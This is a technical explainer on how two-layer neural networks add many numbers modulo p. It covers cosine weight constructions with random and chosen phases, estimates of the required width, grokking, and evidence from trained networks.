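# Neural networks that add many numbers modulo p: explicit weights, required width and required data

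## Adding many numbers modulo p with a two-layer network

Modular addition is ordinary addition with wrap-round: when the total reaches a fixed number p, the modulus, counting starts again at 0. Hours on a clock add this way with p = 12. With k numbers to add, the task is to compute

(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ) mod p,

where each of the k numbers, the operands, is a whole number from 0 to p − 1. Take p = 7 and the operands 3, 5, 6 and 4. Their ordinary sum is 18, which leaves the remainder (or residue) 4 on division by 7, so the answer is 4.

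Since about 2022, the two-operand version has been a standard test case for studying how neural networks compute. Researchers can list all its inputs and know the correct answer to each, and the small networks that learn it use an algorithm simple enough to read from their weights, which are cosine waves. The task grows quickly with more operands, because k operands have p^k possible inputs. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, trained networks on four operands with p = 47, which gives 47^4 = 4,879,681 inputs. Their network had 2,944 hidden neurons and so about 692,000 weights, roughly one for every seven inputs.

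### The network and its inputs

The network receives each operand in one-hot encoding, as a vector of p entries with a 1 in that number's position and 0 everywhere else. With p = 7, the number 3 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Any two different one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so the encoding contains no information about arithmetic, such as that 4 follows 3 or that 0 follows 6. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compared the resulting problem to a Sudoku, because the network is given some cells of a table of abstract symbols and has to fill in the others.

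A two-layer network has one layer of hidden neurons between input and output. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a list of p weights just picks out one of them, so hidden neuron i amounts to k small lookup tables, uᵢ,₁ to uᵢ,ₖ, whose entries it adds up. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation, and passes the result on to each possible answer c with an output weight wᵢ(c). With H hidden neurons (H is the width), the score of answer c is

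logit(c) = Σᵢ wᵢ(c) · σ(uᵢ,₁(a₁) + … + uᵢ,ₖ(aₖ)), with i running from 1 to H.

The answer with the highest logit is the network's prediction.

The network here uses separate embeddings, meaning that each operand position has its own tables. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) instead uses shared embeddings, with one table per neuron for all positions. The output of such a network depends only on how often each number occurs, not on the order. A sum doesn't depend on the order either, so no needed information is lost, and the 4,879,681 ordered inputs above reduce to 230,300 distinct ones.

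The activation must be nonlinear. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sequential Group Composition* that no linear map takes the encoded operands to their encoded sum when the encodings are shifted to have mean zero. A version of their argument also works for logits. Without the nonlinearity, each logit is a sum of contributions, one from each operand. When one operand is fixed and the others run through all their values, every answer is correct equally often, so that operand's average contribution to the correct logit equals its average contribution across all p logits. Adding the contributions from all operands shows that the correct logit is on average no higher than the mean of all p logits, so it can't be the highest on every input.

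### Why a cosine can stand for a residue

Picture the residues 0 to p − 1 spaced evenly round a circle. Adding a number is then a rotation, and wrap-round comes for free, since a full turn changes nothing. Write s for the ordinary sum of the operands, and consider the function

cos(2πζ(s − c)/p)

for a whole number ζ, the frequency. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, so only when p divides ζ(s − c). If p is prime and ζ is not a multiple of p, then p has to divide s − c, which means that c is the correct answer. So any single nonzero frequency identifies the answer. Primality matters here. With p = 6 and ζ = 2, an answer that is off by 3 also scores a full 1.

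One frequency is enough in principle but leaves little room for error. The neighbours of the correct answer score cos(2πζ′/p) for some ζ′, and whichever frequency one picks, two wrong answers score as high as cos(2π/p). For p = 47 that is 0.991, against 1 for the correct one. Summing over frequencies fixes this. Frequencies ζ and p − ζ give the same cosine, so there are (p − 1)/2 different ones, and for p = 7 that makes three:

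| Distance of c from the correct answer | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 | ζ = 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The highest-scoring wrong answer differs from one frequency to the next, but summing over all the frequencies gives every wrong answer the same score. For every odd prime p, the sum is (p − 1)/2 at the correct answer and −1/2 at every wrong one. When c is wrong, the p angles for ζ = 0 to p − 1 are evenly spaced round the circle, so their cosines add to 0. Removing the ζ = 0 term, which is 1, leaves −1, and halving this gives −1/2 because each frequency occurs twice. For p = 47, the correct answer scores 23 and every wrong one scores −0.5.

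Trained networks don't always use every available frequency. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind language models) that added two numbers modulo 113. The transformer relied on 5 of the 56 available frequencies. A weighted sum of cosines at those five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits, and replacing the logits with this sum slightly reduced the test error. A few frequencies can separate the answers well, though less evenly than the full set does.

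### Two operands: Gromov's construction

The remaining problem is how a network that only adds up table entries and applies an activation can produce a cosine of the *sum*. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, solved it for two operands by writing the weights down directly. Give a neuron one frequency ζ and three phases (horizontal shifts) φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃. Its two input tables and its output weights are the cosines of

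A = 2πζa₁/p + φ₁, B = 2πζa₂/p + φ₂, C = 2πζc/p + φ₃.

The activation is squaring. Expanding the square gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The useful piece is cos(A + B), which comes from the product 2 cos A cos B and contains both operands added together. Multiplying it by the output weight cos C splits it in two:

cos(A + B) · cos C = ½ cos(A + B − C) + ½ cos(A + B + C).

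If we choose φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the phases in A + B − C cancel, and the first half becomes ½ cos(2πζ(a₁ + a₂ − c)/p), the function from the previous section.

Multiplying out the whole neuron gives nine cosines, which are the wanted term and eight cross terms. In a single neuron, the cross terms can give a wrong answer a higher logit than the correct one. For example, with p = 7, ζ = 1 and all phases 0, the operands 3 and 5 have sum 1 modulo 7. The squared value is (−0.90 − 0.22)² ≈ 1.26, so the neuron adds 1.26 × 0.62 ≈ 0.79 to the logit of the correct answer 1, and 1.26 × 1 = 1.26 to the logit of the wrong answer 0. It favours 0 for all other operands too, because the input only sets the overall size of its contribution, while the output weights fix the ranking of the answers. The wanted term contributes 0.50 of the 0.79, but the cross terms outweigh its effect on the ranking.

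Summing over many neurons isolates the wanted term. After the choice φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, each cross term still has a leftover phase, such as 2φ₁ + 2φ₂ or φ₁ − φ₂. Gromov draws φ₁ and φ₂ at random for every neuron, so the wanted terms add up while the cross terms mostly cancel. With 100 neurons at one frequency, the wanted terms sum to 50 at the correct answer, while a cross term of the same amplitude typically sums to about 3.5. When every frequency is included, the logits approach the spike in the table. The result is approximate at any finite width but becomes more accurate as width increases. Networks that Gromov trained by gradient descent reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than these formulas did, because training can adjust individual phases so that they cancel better than random ones.

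If both operands use the same embedding table, then φ₁ = φ₂, so the leftover phase φ₁ − φ₂ is zero in every neuron and two cross terms never cancel. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the logits then have smaller peaks at 2a₁ and 2a₂, in addition to the peak at a₁ + a₂. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the smaller peaks are at 6 and 3. They are half as high as the true peak when the operands differ, so the network still answers correctly, but by a smaller margin.

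There is good evidence that training produces this kind of solution. He et al. trained 512 neurons with p = 23 and the ReLU activation, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to 0. Every neuron ended up with a single frequency and an output phase twice its input phase, as φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ requires when both inputs share a table. They then replaced ReLU with squaring, without retraining, and accuracy stayed at 100%. With cubing, it fell to 3.6%, about chance, because cubing has no even part and so never yields the product cos A cos B. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports the same phase rule in ReLU networks whose input weights look more like square waves than cosines.

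### What changes with k operands

For k operands the network must compute cos(A₁ + … + Aₖ − C), which is harder because it requires the product cos A₁ · cos A₂ · … · cos Aₖ. With two operands, squaring supplied the product cos A cos B. The averaging argument against linear networks also shows that the network needs some term involving all k operands. If you know only k − 1 of the operands, every answer is still equally likely, so terms that each involve fewer than k operands can't raise the correct logit above the average. Squaring is therefore not enough for three operands, because each term it produces involves at most two.

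The natural replacement is the power activation z^k. In the expansion of (cos A₁ + … + cos Aₖ)^k, the product of all k cosines appears k! times, along with many other products. For k = 4, the expansion has 35 different products, and only one contains all four operands. That product is a mixture of eight cosines, cos(A₁ ± A₂ ± A₃ ± A₄), and only the one with all plus signs is useful. The other 34 products and the other seven cosines have to cancel across neurons. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) extends Gromov's weights to any number of operands, using a width that grows exponentially with k.

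When p = 2, the operands are bits and their sum modulo 2 is their parity, which is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. The only nonzero frequency gives cos(π(a₁ + … + aₖ)), which is the product of k signs, +1 for each 0 and −1 for each 1. Huang and Li accordingly describe modular addition as a generalisation of parity. Parity is a standard hard case for gradient training, at least when the relevant bits are at unknown positions among many others.

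### Neurons, examples and training steps

The difficulty of adding k numbers modulo p can be measured in three ways. The first is how many hidden neurons a network needs for *some* choice of weights to get every input right. The second is how many labelled examples the network must fit before it also gets the unseen inputs right. The third is how many training steps gradient descent takes to reach such weights.

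Huang and Li show that with a sine activation, two hidden neurons are enough to add k numbers modulo p, for any fixed k. By a separate theorem, a number of training examples roughly proportional to p is enough for any sine network of fixed width that fits them to generalize. Neither theorem establishes whether gradient descent would find such a network, or how long it would take.

Training time needs separate treatment partly because of grokking, or delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training examples early but does badly on new inputs until it has trained on the same examples for much longer. Power and colleagues introduced the term with the example of division modulo 97, where training accuracy was close to perfect within a thousand steps but accuracy on unseen inputs took nearly a million steps to reach the same level.

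The same network and data can give opposite results, depending on how one trains and when one stops. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained wide two-operand networks on 80% of all pairs, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, the networks fitted the training set but scored 0 on the test pairs. With a small amount of weight decay, they got almost everything right. Weight decay isn't always necessary, though, since Gromov's networks generalised without it.

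Networks also need more training steps to generalise when they have fewer examples. On a different table, the composition of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues trained on 25–30% of the entries and found that removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. How the delay depends on k is less clear. Li and colleagues saw weaker grokking in transformers as k rose from 2 to 5, but they also lowered p from 97 to 5 to keep the datasets comparable in size, so the effect may be due to the modulus as much as to the number of operands.

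## Writing down the weights: cosines with random phases

Gromov's construction needs few changes to handle k operands. Each neuron gets k input tables instead of two, and a k-th power replaces the square. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives the weights for a slightly more general task,

(c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₖaₖ) mod p,

in which fixed coefficients c₁ to cₖ, none of them divisible by p, multiply the operands. Plain addition is the case where every coefficient is 1. Since c now stands for the coefficients, q will stand for a possible answer.

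### The recipe

To build a network of width H:

1. Give the neurons the frequencies ζ = 1, 2, …, H, one each.
2. For every neuron, draw k phases φ₁ to φₖ independently and uniformly from the full circle.
3. Set the neuron's input weight for value aₛ of operand s to α cos(2πζcₛaₛ/p + φₛ).
4. Set its output weight for answer q to α cos(−2πζq/p − φ₁ − … − φₖ).
5. Use the power activation z^k, and take α = (2^k/(H·k!))^(1/(k+1)).

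Only the remainder of ζ modulo p matters, so the frequencies repeat every p neurons, and a wide network uses each frequency about equally often. Neurons whose frequency is a multiple of p have constant tables and add the same amount to every logit, which wastes one neuron in p.

A coefficient cₛ makes the wave for operand s run cₛ times as fast. Because p is prime, multiplying the residues by cₛ only reorders the entries in the table, so coefficients require no extra neurons.

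The amplitude α sets the scale of the logits. The k-th power turns the α of the input weights into α^k, and the output weight contributes one more factor, so each neuron's output is proportional to α^(k+1). Setting α^(k+1) = 2^k/(H·k!) puts the correct logit near 1 and the wrong ones near 0. For k = 3 and H = 1,000, α is about 0.19. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) gives the two-operand amplitude as (2/H)^(−1/3), but its derivation requires the exponent +1/3. This misprint makes the logits far too large but doesn't change the predictions, because the ranking of the answers doesn't depend on α.

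### Expanding the cube

Three operands are enough to see how the recipe works. Write A₁, A₂ and A₃ for the angles inside the three input cosines, and C = 2πζq/p + φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ for the output angle (its sign makes no difference to a cosine). Leaving out α, the neuron raises cos A₁ + cos A₂ + cos A₃ to the third power, which gives

cos³A₁ + cos³A₂ + cos³A₃ + 3(cos²A₁ cos A₂ + five similar products) + 6 cos A₁ cos A₂ cos A₃.

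The last product contains all three operands. It splits into four cosines:

6 cos A₁ cos A₂ cos A₃ = (3/2)·[cos(A₁ + A₂ + A₃) + cos(A₁ + A₂ − A₃) + cos(A₁ − A₂ + A₃) + cos(−A₁ + A₂ + A₃)].

Multiplying by the output weight cos C splits each of these again, into one cosine with −C and one with +C, each with half the coefficient. One of the eight results is

(3/4)·cos(A₁ + A₂ + A₃ − C) = (3/4)·cos(2πζ(c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + c₃a₃ − q)/p),

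in which all the phases have cancelled. For general k the coefficient of this term is k!/2^k. The factor k! counts the orders in which the k cosines can be multiplied, k − 1 of the halvings come from splitting their product, and the last comes from cos C. The amplitude α removes this coefficient again, so each neuron adds 1/H times the wanted cosine to the logit.

For k = 3 the whole expansion has 44 cosines, against nine for two operands. These are examples of each kind:

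| Cosine | Coefficient | Leftover phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cos(A₁ + A₂ + A₃ − C) | 0.75 | none |
| cos(A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + C) | 0.75 | 2φ₁ + 2φ₂ + 2φ₃ |
| cos(A₁ + A₂ − A₃ − C) | 0.75 | −2φ₃ |
| cos(2A₁ + A₂ − C) | 0.375 | φ₁ − φ₃ |
| cos(3A₁ − C) | 0.125 | 2φ₁ − φ₂ − φ₃ |
| cos(A₁ − C) | 1.875 | −φ₂ − φ₃ |

All 43 unwanted cosines keep a random phase, and unwanted cosines do so for any k. The output angle contains each φₛ exactly once, so the phases can cancel only against A₁ + … + Aₖ, where every operand appears once and with the same sign. Among the products in a k-th power, only the product of all k cosines yields that combination.

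The last row of the table describes the largest unwanted terms. A product such as cos A₁ cos²A₂ contains a multiple of cos A₁, because cos²A₂ averages ½. These multiples add up to six cosines that each depend on a single operand and have 2.5 times the amplitude of the wanted cosine. Together the six make up 73% of the neuron's average squared output.

Summing over H neurons works as it did for two operands. At the correct answer, the sum of the wanted cosines grows in proportion to H, while the sum of the unwanted ones typically grows only in proportion to √H. Dividing by H gives the correct answer a signal of 1, with noise of order 1/√H. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* says the unwanted terms are suppressed by 1/H, while Doshi and colleagues give corrections of order 1/√H. The two agree if the first means the variance of the noise and the second its typical size.

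### How much noise a given width leaves

Doshi (2025), in *Science of Deep Learning*, restates the recipe as a theorem about networks of "sufficient width" and explains that this width must grow exponentially with k because the number of unwanted terms does. The theorem doesn't specify the width, but the weights are explicit enough to estimate it. The estimate that follows does not come from any of these works.

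Take the logit of a wrong answer. When all frequencies occur equally often, its wanted cosines add up to 0, so whatever remains is noise. Each neuron contributes 1/H times

(2^k/k!) · (cos A₁ + … + cos Aₖ)^k · cos C,

and the neurons' phases are independent, so the variance of the logit is V/H, where V is the average square of this expression. The square of cos C contributes a factor of about ½. That leaves the average of (cos A₁ + … + cos Aₖ)^(2k) over random angles. In its expansion, any product with an odd power of some cosine averages to zero. An even power cos^(2n) averages (2n)!/(4^n·(n!)²). Putting these into the multinomial expansion gives

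average = ((2k)!/4^k) · T, with T = the sum of 1/(n₁!·n₂!·…·nₖ!)²

over all ways to write k = n₁ + … + nₖ with whole numbers from 0 upwards. Multiplying by ½ and by (2^k/k!)² cancels the powers of 2 and 4 and leaves

V = ½ · C(2k, k) · T,

where C(2k, k) = (2k)!/(k!)² is the number of ways to choose k things from 2k. For k = 2, the possible pairs are (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), so T = 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5. C(4, 2) is 6, and V = 4.5.

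This calculation omits two small corrections. Replacing cos² C by ½ ignores a term that changes sign from frequency to frequency and averages out. The variance is also the average square minus the square of the average, and subtracting the latter lowers V by another ½ for a wrong logit. Neither correction matters much for k > 2.

We can estimate accuracy from the noise if we also assume that the p logits are independent and normally distributed, with variance V/H and mean 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The network is right when the correct answer's logit exceeds the other p − 1. For p = 23, this happens about half the time at H = 4V and about 99% of the time at H = 20V. At H = 40V, the network still gets roughly one input in 10,000 wrong.

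| Operands k | V | Width for about 50% | Width for about 99% | Width for one error in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.5 | 18 | 90 | 180 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 100 | 520 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 165 | 660 | 3,300 | 6,600 |
| 5 | 1,119 | 4,500 | 22,000 | 45,000 |
| 6 | 7,886 | 32,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |

Successive extra operands multiply V by 5.7, 6.4, 6.8 and 7.0. The factor keeps rising slowly towards about 8.4, since V behaves like 8.4^k/k for large k. The modulus matters far less. A larger p adds wrong answers that could score highest by chance, but the tails of a bell curve are thin, so going from p = 23 to p = 97 raises the width needed for 99% accuracy by only about a quarter.

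For small k, the network has more weights than the addition table has entries. At k = 3, the 1,000 neurons have 92,000 weights in total, while the table has 23³ = 12,167 entries. But each additional operand multiplies the size of the table by 23 and the size of the network by at most 8.4, so the network eventually becomes smaller than the table. At k = 6, the network has about 52 million weights and the table has 148 million entries.

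### Checking the estimate

The best available test uses two operands. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports the accuracy of networks built with exactly these weights with p = 97, averaged over 40 random draws. The predictions in this table come from the bell-curve model with V = 4.5.

| Width H | H/V | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 3.6 | 29% | 19.5% |
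| 32 | 7.1 | 57% | 61.5% |
| 64 | 14 | 88% | 95.6% |
| 96 | 21 | 97.3% | 99.65% |
| 128 | 28 | 99.5% | 99.97% |
| 192 | 43 | 99.98% | 100.00% |

The model correctly predicts where the rise occurs but underestimates performance above 32 neurons, probably partly because the correct logit doesn't follow a symmetric bell curve. A neuron's largest contributions to this logit are positive and occur when the input cosines are all near 1 or all near −1. With two operands and unscaled weights, a neuron adds between −0.5 and 4 to the correct logit, with an average of 0.5, so the correct logit rarely falls far below its mean. At width 16 the model overestimates performance, as expected when most of the 48 frequencies are missing.

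The same source tests ReLU and calculates a mean contribution of 0.135 per neuron, with a variance of 0.232. Dividing the variance by the square of the mean gives the counterpart of V, about 12.7, so ReLU should need roughly three times the width of squaring. Squaring reached 95.6% at width 64, while ReLU rose from 92.2% at width 192 to 97.9% at width 256, so the measured factor is between three and four.

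The only usable data point for three operands comes from *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, which includes networks that evaluate polynomials in two variables, such as (2a₁⁴a₂ + a₁²a₂² + 3a₁a₂³) mod 97. Separate subnetworks compute the three terms, and an adder with 2,000 neurons and a cubic activation sums them. Accuracy was 100% over all p² inputs, both for p = 23 and for p = 97, which is consistent with the estimate, since 2,000 neurons is 77V. The match is worse for the average squared error per logit, which is estimated at about 0.013 but reported as 0.0077 for p = 97 and 0.0098 to 0.0102 for p = 23. It is unclear why the networks have less noise than an average draw of phases should give, but the discrepancy is at most a factor of 1.7, which is small next to the factor of about six between one k and the next.

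*Grokking Modular Polynomials* directly tested how the required width depends on the number of operands k, using p = 23. It reports accuracy on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, taking the best of 10 random draws of the weights at each width. Accuracy reached 100% with enough neurons, and the number needed grew exponentially with k. The estimate agrees with this pattern, since each added operand multiplies the estimated width by 5.7 to 7, which gives nearly equal steps on a logarithmic axis.

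The test makes the required widths look smaller than they are, for two reasons. It keeps the best of 10 draws, which favours lucky phases and matters most near the threshold. It also checks only 10,000 inputs, so a network that gets them all right may still be wrong on others. A network with an error rate of 0.03% would pass about one time in 20, and with six operands it would be wrong on about 44,000 of the 148 million inputs. For no errors at all at k = 6, the bell-curve model predicts a required width of roughly 76V, or 600,000 neurons, although it is least reliable that far out in the tails.

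### Why the recipe uses every frequency

One nonzero frequency is enough to identify the answer, so all the neurons in a network could share the same one. For two operands and ReLU, Wang and colleagues prove that with random phases, the probability of a correct prediction tends to 1 as the width grows, whatever nonzero frequencies the neurons have.

Networks that all work in the limit can need very different widths. If all neurons share one frequency, the logits form a single cosine wave over the possible answers, and noise shifts its peak sideways. The prediction is wrong when the shift exceeds π/p, half the angle between neighbouring answers on the circle. Keeping the shift below this angle 99% of the time requires a width of about 0.67·p²·V. For p = 23 this is roughly 360V, compared with 20V when the neurons cover all the frequencies, and the gap widens as p grows.

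Experiments with two operands support this. He and colleagues compared networks with the same number of neurons but different sets of frequencies and phases. The gap between the correct logit and the wrong ones was largest when the network used every frequency with evenly spread phases. Choosing the phases deliberately may also reduce the number of neurons needed, because evenly spread phases can cancel the unwanted terms exactly, while random phases cancel them only on average.

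### Two ways to fail

Accuracy falls gradually as a network becomes too narrow. The wanted term is still at full strength, but on some inputs the noise gives a wrong answer a higher score than the correct one. Adding neurons helps at a predictable rate, as in the two-operand networks above, where accuracy rose from 19.5% at width 16 to 61.5% at width 32 and 95.6% at width 64.

A power that is too low, such as z² for three operands, never produces the product of all the cosines. Accuracy is then near chance, 1/p, and extra neurons don't help because there is no signal for them to strengthen.

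A power higher than k doesn't always work either. A product of cosines can produce A₁ + … + Aₖ only if each cosine occurs in it an odd number of times, and a sum of k odd numbers has the same parity as k. So with random phases, z^m works only if m is at least k and has the same parity as k. For three operands, z³ and z⁵ can produce this term but z⁴ can't.

The results He and colleagues got by swapping activations fit this rule for k = 2. Besides squaring and cubing, they tried fourth and eighth powers, and accuracy stayed at 100%. With the first power, which is the same as no activation, accuracy was 4.1%, about the same as the 4.3% expected from random guessing.

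Doubling the width is an easy way to tell the two failures apart. If poor accuracy improves, the network needs more neurons. If it stays at 1/p, the activation is probably the cause.

### Do trained networks find these weights?

To test whether gradient descent finds a similar solution, *Grokking Modular Polynomials* also reports training a network with 5,000 hidden neurons on four operands with p = 11. The network trained on half of the 11⁴ = 14,641 inputs, using the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.005 and a weight decay of 5. (Doshi's dissertation shows the same experiment under a general setup with 500 neurons and squaring. Squaring can't add four operands, so the settings given here are the original paper's.) The network grokked, and its weights were periodic by the end of training.

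The run is evidence about the kind of solution that training finds, but only weak evidence about how many neurons training needs. For k = 4, 5,000 neurons is about 30V, and at that width random phases alone should give the wrong answer on only about one input in 2,000 when p = 11. The network also had 275,000 weights for roughly 7,300 training examples, so it had ample capacity to memorise them.

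The evidence that the weights were periodic comes from a number called the inverse participation ratio, which Gromov borrowed from the physics of localised waves. It measures how far a table of p weights concentrates on a single frequency. Take the discrete Fourier transform of the table, which splits it into waves, and let f_ν be the strength of the wave with frequency ν. The ratio is

(sum of |f_ν|⁴) / (sum of |f_ν|²)².

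If only one f_ν is nonzero, the ratio is 1. If all p of them are equally strong, it is p/p² = 1/p. A neuron's ratio is the average of the ratios for its k input tables and its output weights, and a network's ratio is the average over its neurons.

Computing this ratio with a standard Fourier routine gives ½, because the transform of a real cosine has two equal peaks, at ν and at p − ν. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* states that its exact weights have a ratio of 1, which is true only if one counts the two peaks as a single frequency.

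The ratio needed to count as evidence depends on p. If mirror peaks are counted once, random Gaussian weights give an average ratio of about 0.04 for p = 97. For p = 11, the average is already about 0.3 because the weights have only five nonzero frequencies to spread over. The relevant comparison in the four-operand run is therefore between the ratios before and after training. The network's average ratio rose throughout training, and the neurons' ratios ended up close to 1.

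The ratio is also lower for some shapes that work perfectly well. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, ReLU networks learned input weights shaped roughly like square waves. A square wave contains weaker waves at three times, five times and higher odd multiples of its main frequency, so even an ideal one scores only 2/3.

Doshi and colleagues tested whether the neurons with high ratios do the arithmetic. They trained networks with 500 neurons to add two numbers modulo 97, using half of all pairs and replacing 35% of the training labels with random ones. Without weight decay, a network could memorise the false labels and still get nearly all the unseen pairs right. Its neurons fell into a high-ratio group and a low-ratio group. When the researchers removed neurons one by one from the low end, the network stopped reproducing the false labels but kept its accuracy on unseen pairs.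 Removing them from the high end did the reverse. These removals are stronger evidence than a correlation, because deleting a group changed exactly the behaviour it was supposed to produce.

In Gromov's two-operand networks, the average ratio rose slowly from the start of training, long before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. It rose faster around the time the network generalised and kept rising after the network had stopped making mistakes. It levelled off below the value for the exact weights, so some noise remained.

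But a high ratio doesn't guarantee a working network. It doesn't measure whether a neuron's tables share a frequency or whether the output phase equals the sum of the input phases, and a neuron needs both to produce the wanted term. Even when some neurons meet both conditions, the rest of the network can outweigh them. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, two-operand ReLU networks trained with 30% false labels scored 0.4% on held-out pairs, although their most periodic neurons satisfied the phase rule. Replacing each neuron's weights with ideal waves of equal strength (square for the inputs, cosine for the outputs), while keeping its main frequency and phases, raised the accuracy to 95.8%.

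## Choosing the phases so that a smaller network is exact

When the phases are chosen well instead of at random, the unwanted cosines cancel exactly and the network needs far fewer neurons. Li and colleagues and Marchetti and colleagues both give such weights for any number of operands, using the power activation z^k. The construction by Marchetti and colleagues is smaller and has three steps.

### Step 1: sign patterns isolate the product

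Write z₁ to zₖ for the k table entries that a neuron adds up. The neuron outputs (z₁ + … + zₖ)^k, but only the product z₁z₂…zₖ is useful. Neurons that differ only in the signs of their weights can isolate it. For two operands,

(z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)² = 4z₁z₂.

Three operands take four neurons:

(z₁ + z₂ + z₃)³ − (z₁ + z₂ − z₃)³ − (z₁ − z₂ + z₃)³ + (z₁ − z₂ − z₃)³ = 24z₁z₂z₃.

With the values 1, 2 and 3, the left side is 216 − 0 − 8 − 64 = 144, which is 24 × 6. The next table checks the identity term by term. Each entry is a term's sign in the total, after applying the plus or minus in front of the cube.

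| Term | 1st cube | 2nd cube | 3rd cube | 4th cube | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z₁³ | + | − | − | + | 0 |
| z₁²z₂ | + | − | + | − | 0 |
| z₁z₂² | + | − | − | + | 0 |
| z₁z₂z₃ | + | + | + | + | 4 |

The remaining terms cancel in the same way. Each cube contains 6z₁z₂z₃, which gives the 24.

For general k, let ε₁ to εₖ be signs, each +1 or −1. Then

sum of ε₁ε₂…εₖ · (ε₁z₁ + … + εₖzₖ)^k = 2^(k−1) · k! · z₁z₂…zₖ,

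where the sum runs over the 2^(k−1) sign patterns with ε₁ = +1. To see why, start with all 2^k patterns and take a term in which some operand appears an even number of times. Flipping that operand's sign leaves the term unchanged but reverses the factor ε₁ε₂…εₖ, so the contributions cancel in pairs. A term survives only if every operand appears an odd number of times, and a term of degree k has room for each operand just once. Reversing all k signs at once changes nothing, because the power and the factor in front both pick up (−1)^k. Half of the patterns are therefore enough.

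Marchetti and colleagues prove that the cancellation also works for other polynomial activations of degree k, although these generally need all 2^k patterns. It fails for higher degrees. With three operands, for example, z⁵ leaves terms such as z₁³z₂z₃.

Flipping the sign of a cosine is the same as shifting its phase by half a turn. The neurons therefore still have cosine weights, and each output phase is still the sum of the input phases.

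### Step 2: k + 1 phases remove the flipped signs

Step 1 leaves the product cos A₁ · … · cos Aₖ, multiplied by the output weight cos C. Multiplying it out gives 2^k cosines:

cos A₁ · … · cos Aₖ · cos C = (1/2^k) · [sum of cos(±A₁ ± … ± Aₖ − C) over all choices of sign].

We can keep only the cosine with all plus signs by giving all k operands the same phase θ, which makes the output phase kθ. The phases cancel in that cosine. In a cosine with r minus signs, each minus sign turns a +θ into −θ, which leaves a phase of −2rθ.

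Now build the group of neurons from Step 1 k + 1 times, with θ = πj/(k + 1) for j = 1 to k + 1. For three operands, these phases are 45°, 90°, 135° and 180°:

| Minus signs r | Number of cosines | Leftover phases at the four values of θ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0°, 0°, 0°, 0° |
| 1 | 3 | 270°, 180°, 90°, 0° |
| 2 | 3 | 180°, 0°, 180°, 0° |
| 3 | 1 | 90°, 180°, 270°, 0° |

In every row except the first, the phases balance around the circle, so their cosines add to zero. This holds for any k because r runs from 1 to k and so is never a multiple of k + 1. The values of θ cover only half a circle because the leftover phases change at least twice as fast as θ.

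With only k equally spaced phases, the cosine with r = k would not cancel. It peaks where the answer is *minus* the correct sum, and this false peak would be as high as the true one.

### Step 3: repeat for every frequency

For every frequency ζ from 1 to (p − 1)/2, every j from 1 to k + 1 and every sign pattern with ε₁ = +1, the network has one neuron with

- input weights εₛ · cos(2πζaₛ/p + πj/(k + 1)) for operand s
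- output weight ε₁ε₂…εₖ · cos(2πζq/p + πjk/(k + 1)) for answer q.

If s is the sum of the operands, the neurons at one frequency add up to exactly

((k + 1)!/2) · cos(2πζ(s − q)/p).

For the operands 3 and 5 with p = 7, the single neuron in the earlier example preferred the wrong answer 0 to the correct answer 1. At the same frequency, ζ = 1, the exact construction uses six neurons in three pairs:

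| Phase θ of the pair | Added to the logit of 1 (correct) | Added to the logit of 0 (wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60° | 2.40 | 1.21 |
| 120° | 0.10 | −0.14 |
| 180° | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Sum | 3.00 | 1.87 |

The last pair still gives 0 the higher value, but the other two outweigh it. The sums are 3 and 3 × 0.62, as the formula predicts. With all three frequencies, the network has 18 neurons. For any operands, the correct answer gets a logit of 9 and every wrong answer gets −1.5.

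### How much smaller the network becomes

The construction uses (k + 1) · 2^(k−1) neurons per frequency. Marchetti and colleagues write the total as

H = (k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · ⌊p/2⌋,

where ⌊p/2⌋ is p/2 rounded down, which equals (p − 1)/2 for odd p. Li and colleagues need H = 2^(2k−2) · (p − 1). The table compares the two for p = 23, next to the earlier estimate for random phases.

| Operands k | Li and colleagues | Marchetti and colleagues | Random phases, about 99% accuracy |
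| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 88 | 66 | 90 |
| 3 | 352 | 176 | 520 |
| 4 | 1,408 | 440 | 3,300 |
| 5 | 5,632 | 1,056 | 22,000 |

Each extra operand multiplies the width of Li and colleagues' network by 4. In the smaller construction, going from two operands to three multiplies the width by 2.7, and this factor falls towards 2 as k grows.

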